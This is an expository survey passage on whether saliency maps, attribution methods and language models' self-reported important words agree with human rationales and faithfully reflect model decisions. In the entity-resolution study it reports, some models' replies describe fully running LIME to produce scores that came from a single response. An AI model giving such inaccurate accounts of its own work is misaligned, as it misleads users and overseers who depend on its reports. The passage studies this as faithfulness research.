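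A third test measured accuracy on partly hidden pictures, without using saliency maps of the networks. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible against scrambled noise. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy improved as more pixels appeared. Harmonised networks, especially the transformer, followed the human curve more closely than ordinary networks of similar accuracy, although they hadn't been trained to do so.

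This result matters because training on an explanation can change the explanation more than the model, as seems to have happened with attention in the recurrent hate-speech network. A gradient is harder than attention to change without changing the model's behaviour, since it is the slope of the output itself, but it describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the picture. The timed experiment shows that harmonised networks also behave differently when most of the picture is missing. But the pictures were unlike anything in the networks' training data, and the researchers chose the visible pixels using Clicktionary's maps, which favours a network trained to use such pixels. Greying out patches of ordinary photographs, as LIME does, would be a useful further check.

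Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that harmonising also made networks significantly better at predicting how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), which harmonised six networks to study the same area, calls the method a partial solution.

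### Accuracy and agreement in newer classifiers

Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison of accuracy and agreement using hundreds of networks from a public library covering about a decade of computer vision. About 30% of the networks classified ImageNet pictures as accurately as people, and four did better. As accuracy increased, agreement with ClickMe again rose up to a point and then dropped steeply.

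This time an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the highest agreement, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps. That fits with the students' preference for maps from adversarially trained networks, and here the comparison was with what people had marked before seeing any explanation. Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients, whereas Fel and colleagues had used plain ones, which may partly explain why different networks top the two rankings.

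Training data and training method predicted agreement among less accurate networks but not among more accurate ones, so collecting more data of the same kind seems unlikely to restore agreement.

Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks have found cues that people don't use, such as background textures and overall image statistics. Fel and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that some of the improvement on ImageNet comes from shortcuts in the dataset. In either case, low agreement may accurately reflect a difference between how the networks and people work. An attribution method that restored agreement for these networks without any change in their training might therefore be misrepresenting what they rely on.

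The newest classifier that Linsley and colleagues name is EVA-02, released in 2023. ClickMe scores for leading models of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to be public, so the downward trend is established only up to about 2023. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses the dataset and follows Fel and colleagues' procedure, but the classifiers it tests are experimental, built to study combining image recognition with modelling how images are distributed. Companies rarely give outsiders the access needed to make gradient maps of their best models, but an outside researcher could still compare ClickMe maps with LIME explanations of those models.

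Some research on models that handle both images and text uses other human measures. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the models' attention maps with people's eye movements and brain activity. The component that processes the image affected how well the maps predicted brain activity, while the component that produces the text made no detectable difference. The opposite was true for eye movements. A model can therefore move closer to people on one measure without doing so on the other, and neither measure involves asking people which parts of the picture they would use to name the object.

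## Whether a language model's own list of important words agrees better with people

A classifier like BERT outputs only labels, so researchers have to use its outputs or gradients to work out which words mattered. Users of a chatbot can ask the language model directly which words decided its answer. If it has called the review "This plot drags but the acting is wonderful and moving" positive, for example, it might list "wonderful" and "moving".

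LIME might select the same two words, but it would base its choice on changes in the model's output. The model writes its own list by producing a likely continuation of the review, its earlier answer and the new question. Its training data probably include many reviews in which people say why they liked a film, so "wonderful" is a likely reply whether or not the word affected the classification. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, and this training may favour explanations that sound human.

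The list can still be right, because whatever the model has learned about "wonderful" may influence both the label and the list. But when a list matches the annotators' marks, either the model relies on the same words as people or it has learned which words people cite. Masking words can help show which. Annotators know nothing about the model, so if the model's list contains information about its own computation, masking the listed words should change its answer more than masking the annotators' words. This test is informative only for texts where the model and the annotators chose different words.

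### Agreement with annotators

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, tested the open models Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral. Each model classified a text and, if its answer was correct, listed the words that supported it. The texts included two sets of about 250 film-review sentences, one also translated into Danish and Italian. The texts also included 989 news articles, which the models checked for signs of forced labour such as excessive overtime.

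In early trials on the reviews, models listed 80% of the words, while annotators had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore asked the models for at most as many words as the annotators had marked in each sentence. They compared these lists with attributions from LRP, which passes the score for the answer back through the network's layers. From LRP's ranking, they kept the same number of top words. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

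| Texts | Model's list and annotators | LRP and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | 0.53–0.60 (Mixtral 0.32–0.35) | near 0, or slight agreement |
| Film reviews, Danish and Italian | 0.54–0.59 for Llama 3.1, lower for the others | about 0 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.06–0.16 | about 0 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.15–0.27 | about 0 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.15–0.37 | about 0 |
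| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.24–0.44 | about 0 |

On one set of English reviews, the lists from every model except Mixtral agreed better with annotators, measured by F1 score, than different demographic groups of annotators agreed with each other. Some of this advantage is expected, because Brandl and Eberle compared the lists with a majority vote, which is easier to match than individual choices.

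The models had probably also seen the English reviews during training, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that the models had seen the human rationales too. The Danish results make simple memorisation a less likely explanation, since none of the models officially supports Danish. But a model that has learned which English words people cite could apply that knowledge to a translation.

The news articles are less likely to have been in the training data, and agreement on them was lower. List length explains part of the drop, because Brandl and Eberle didn't limit how many words a model could list for this task. For abuse of vulnerability, annotators marked 5% of the words on average and Llama 3.1 listed 23%. At those rates, kappa can't exceed about 0.30, even if the model lists every word the annotators marked.

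LRP scores the whole prompt, and its highest scores typically fell on the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a sign of forced labour. Annotators marked only the text itself, so LRP's low agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean that the models relied on different words than people did. Brandl and Eberle also tried a contrastive version of LRP, which explains why the model gave one answer rather than another, but it didn't consistently agree better with people.

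The form of the explanations also affects agreement. For the news articles, annotators marked whole phrases and the models returned parts of the text, while LRP scores each word or word fragment separately. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle's later revision of the paper, analyses the selected words. For Llama 3.1 on abuse of vulnerability, common function words such as "the" made up 38% of the annotators' selection, 35% of the model's and 14% of LRP's, so some of the agreement between the model and the annotators comes from function words inside phrases. Formatting, such as line breaks and fragments of web addresses, made up 17% of LRP's selection and about 3% of each of the other two.

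The form of the explanation also affected agreement when Sun compared single words with pairs of phrases in the second chapter of the thesis. In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and highlighting "Rodney" alone doesn't show that the model matched the two. A model's own list of single words has the same limitation.

### Masking the listed words

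Brandl and Eberle masked the words chosen by annotators, by the models and by LRP, and measured how far the model's probability for the correct answer fell. The three sets of words had similar effects overall, but their ranking varied with the model and task. For excessive overtime, masking the annotators' words lowered this probability more for Mistral than masking the words Mistral had listed.

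People who had never seen a model therefore identified the words it depended on about as well as the model's own list did. This is hard to interpret for the film reviews, because the lists and the annotators' selections overlap so much. They differ far more on the news articles, but the lists had no consistent advantage there either, even though Llama 3.1's lists were longer than the annotators' selections and masking them removed more of the text.

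This result suggests that much of the lists' agreement with people comes from the model predicting which words people would choose. But the test may also be too weak to detect information about the model, because LRP, which is computed from the model's internals, had no consistent advantage either. A long article can contain so much evidence that masking a small part changes little.

The revised version tests Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in place of Llama 2 and Mixtral, and masks a growing share of the words. The annotators' marks and the models' lists are unordered, so Brandl and Eberle had to choose which words to mask first. For some of the curves, they searched for the words whose masking changed the probability most and started with those. That order comes from querying the model, so a steep curve doesn't show that the annotators or the list had identified the most important words.

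The revision also adds 102 claims about climate change, for which three annotators marked words in the evidence. The annotators agreed little with each other (average kappa 0.36), so a model's list is unlikely to match any one annotator as closely as the lists matched the majority on film reviews.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested two Gemma models and Llama 3. In one task, the models sorted 200 food recall notices into six kinds of hazard. Experts had marked the one or two words in each notice that gave the reason for the recall. The phrases the models named as most important correlated clearly with the experts' marks, yet the models classified the notices poorly, with average F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.36. Finding the words that people consider relevant may therefore be partly separate from using them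 to reach an answer, although some of the mistakes could come from confusion over the category names.

A gradient method also correlated clearly with the experts' marks on this task, so attributions for language models can agree with people. Short texts with one obvious key word are probably easier for every method. Randl and colleagues conclude that a model's own list can correlate with human judgement without fully following the model's decision process.

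They also describe an earlier study in which Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score the importance of the words in 100 film-review texts. The scores from ChatGPT, LIME and occlusion, which hides parts of the text, often disagreed, and no method was clearly more faithful than the others.

### Scores and counterfactuals from the same model

Researchers can also check a self-reported list by asking the same model which change to the input would alter its answer, since the two replies should be related. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) did this for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 on ten datasets. They had no human rationales, so their results concern faithfulness and consistency, not agreement with people.

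For example, a model might say that records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 don't match. It gives "D850" a score of 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "full-frame" 0.1, and says that changing "D850" to "D750" would make the records match. Teofili and colleagues measured alignment as the share of the total score that belongs to the changed features:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_{f\in\text{changed}}s(f)}{\sum_{f}s(f)}.$$

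If those were the only three scores, alignment would be 0.8/1.5 = 0.53. A second measure is the share of changed features that were also top-ranked. The table shows both measures for whole attributes, such as a product's name or price, under three ways of prompting. The model names come from Teofili and colleagues' chart.

| Model, as labelled | Measure | Plain request | Step-by-step reasoning | With examples |
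|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | Alignment | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-5 | Changed features ranked at the top | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Alignment | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changed features ranked at the top | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | Alignment | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 | Changed features ranked at the top | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The labels for ChatGPT-5 and Claude may be the wrong way round. Teofili and colleagues write that Claude had the highest agreement, and that examples improved Claude's alignment but worsened ChatGPT-5's. These statements all fit the figures only if the labels are swapped. With two of the three prompts, Llama 3.1 had the lowest alignment whether or not the labels are swapped. No model's alignment exceeded 0.25 for individual words.

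A counterfactual can also easily get a high alignment score by changing many attributes. If it rewrites every attribute, its alignment is 1, however poor the scores are. The second measure is harder to raise this way, and it was below one half in every case.

Teofili and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring features step by step and tracked how quickly the model's accuracy (F1) fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve suggests a more faithful ranking. The average area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for the models' own scores, but below 0.1 for LEMON, a version of LIME for entity resolution, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the answer changes. The differences were statistically significant for all three models. However, LEMON and CERTA both work by altering the input, so a test that also alters the input may favour them, as Pham and colleagues found for text.

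CERTA's counterfactuals always changed the model's answer, as expected, because CERTA searches until it finds one that does. The models' own attribute-level counterfactuals changed the answer 63% to 81% of the time. A user can check such a counterfactual with one more query, whereas checking a list of words takes many.

The researchers then asked each model how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5's replies usually described a full run of LIME, with formulas for the similarity weights and the linear fit, but some called the scores "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies consistently described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and stated that the model had not run the algorithm. Llama 3.1's replies described a procedure that changed from record to record. LIME requires many separate queries to the model, but these scores came from a single response, so the replies that described running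 LIME could not have been accurate.

Teofili and colleagues' own method, ELLMER, uses the models' lists as a starting point. It collects the features that a model ranks highest under the three prompts, then uses LEMON or CERTA to test mainly those features. ELLMER was nearly as faithful as the full methods and used far less computing. The lists therefore contained some information about what affected the answer, even if their scores were unreliable.

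### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model can also explain itself in sentences. Hong and Roth compared these written rationales with attributions put into words, using their test of how well a reader predicts a model's answer to another question about the same passage. The readers were language models, not people. GPT-5-mini made the predictions, and DeepSeek-R1 repeated part of the test as a check. The table shows the average gains across the three models being explained.

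| Explanation shown to GPT-5-mini | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Top-ranked sentence from an attribution | 13.8 |
| Top-ranked sentence with its most important words | 8.6 |
| Short rationale, written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
| Top-ranked word from an attribution | −0.3 |

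The short rationale is most like a self-reported list, because the model writes both after it has answered. The rationale helped much less than the sentence found by altering the passage. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model generates the answer from the text so far. Such reasoning is therefore more likely to be informative.

Much of the reasoning's benefit came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The same fact would help predict any careful reader's answer.

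Rewriting an attribution can make it more readable without making it more useful. GPT-4o-mini turned the parts of the passage that the attribution had selected into a fluent sentence. People might well find the rewrite more convincing than a fixed template, but it helped GPT-5-mini less than the quoted sentence did, perhaps because rewriting lost some of the exact wording.

### Explaining open-ended answers

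If a user asks a chatbot for advice about a difficult landlord, annotators have no correct label to justify and LIME has no single probability to explain. Annotators can't mark reasons for an answer that the model hasn't written yet, and it may write a different answer on another run.

One solution is to treat the whole response as the output. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt *p* (a word or part of a word) by how much knowing it raises the probability of the response *r*:

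$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_w P(w\mid p_{-i})\,P(r\mid p_{-i},w)}.$$

The denominator replaces token *i* with every token in the vocabulary, weighting each replacement by the probability the model assigns to it given the rest of the prompt. This is close to input marginalisation, except that the replacements come from the language model itself rather than from BERT.

It also has the same weakness with predictable words. If the model gives the original token a probability of *q*, the denominator is at least $q\,P(r\mid p)$, so the score can't exceed $\log(1/q)$. At *q* = 0.9, the limit is 0.105, however much the response depends on that token. This weakness would probably lower the method's agreement with annotators, as it did for input marginalisation. The scores describe only the probabilities that the model assigns to texts, and Shilpika and colleagues don't present them as an account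 of the model's decision process.

A score for the whole response also can't show which part of the prompt led to which part of the response. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, let the user choose a sentence in the response and look for the prompt sentences that influenced it. They reject asking the model itself as circular, because its reply comes from the same process the user wants to check.

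Their method first trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones, such as part of one prompt paired with part of the response to another. A smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit the chosen response sentence. After training, the method can explain a response without querying the language model again.

This means the method needs little computation, but the networks learn mostly from which sentences occur together. Suppose tenants who mention a broken boiler usually also mention the date they moved in. The method might mark the date as important to advice about repairs, even if deleting it would leave the advice unchanged. Training on mismatched pairs is meant to reduce such errors. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational rather than causal. A user could test a result by deleting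 the selected sentence and generating several new responses.

Researchers could still collect human judgements by showing people a chatbot's response and asking which parts of the prompt each sentence draws on. These judgements would differ from ordinary human rationales, because people would be guessing what influenced the chatbot, not giving their own reasons.

### Language models as judges of plausibility

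Collecting such marks from people is slow. Another language model can mark the important sentences or rate how reasonable an explanation looks instead, but this measures agreement between models. Suppose people mark "acting", "wonderful" and "moving" in the ten-word review, while two language models both mark "drags", "wonderful" and "moving". The first model's kappa is 1 against the second model but 0.52 against people.

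Brandl and Eberle's results suggest that how well a language model can stand in for annotators depends on the task. On English film reviews, three of the four models reached a kappa of at least 0.53 with people, so a model's marks would be a rough but usable substitute. On abuse of vulnerability, no model exceeded 0.16, so an explanation could match a model's marks closely and still have little in common with the words people would choose. Open-ended answers may be closer to the second case, since they have no agreed label and models have had fewer human rationales to learn from.

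Using language models as the reference could also unfairly favour self-reported lists over attributions. Models trained on similar text tend to cite similar words, so one model's list may match another's even if neither reflects how the model being explained reached its answer. Averaging over several reference models would reduce the effect of random differences between them, but not of any bias they share.

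Hong and Roth's use of GPT-5-mini is easier to defend than asking a language model to rate plausibility, because they scored its predictions against the answers the explained models had given. A language model's plausibility rating has nothing comparable to check it against. Their test still doesn't show that the same explanations would help people as much.

A study that needs a language model as judge can have people mark a random sample of the same texts. For each task, it should then report how well the judge agrees with those people and how well they agree with one another. The sample should also include attributions and self-reported lists, to show whether the judge prefers the lists more strongly than people do.
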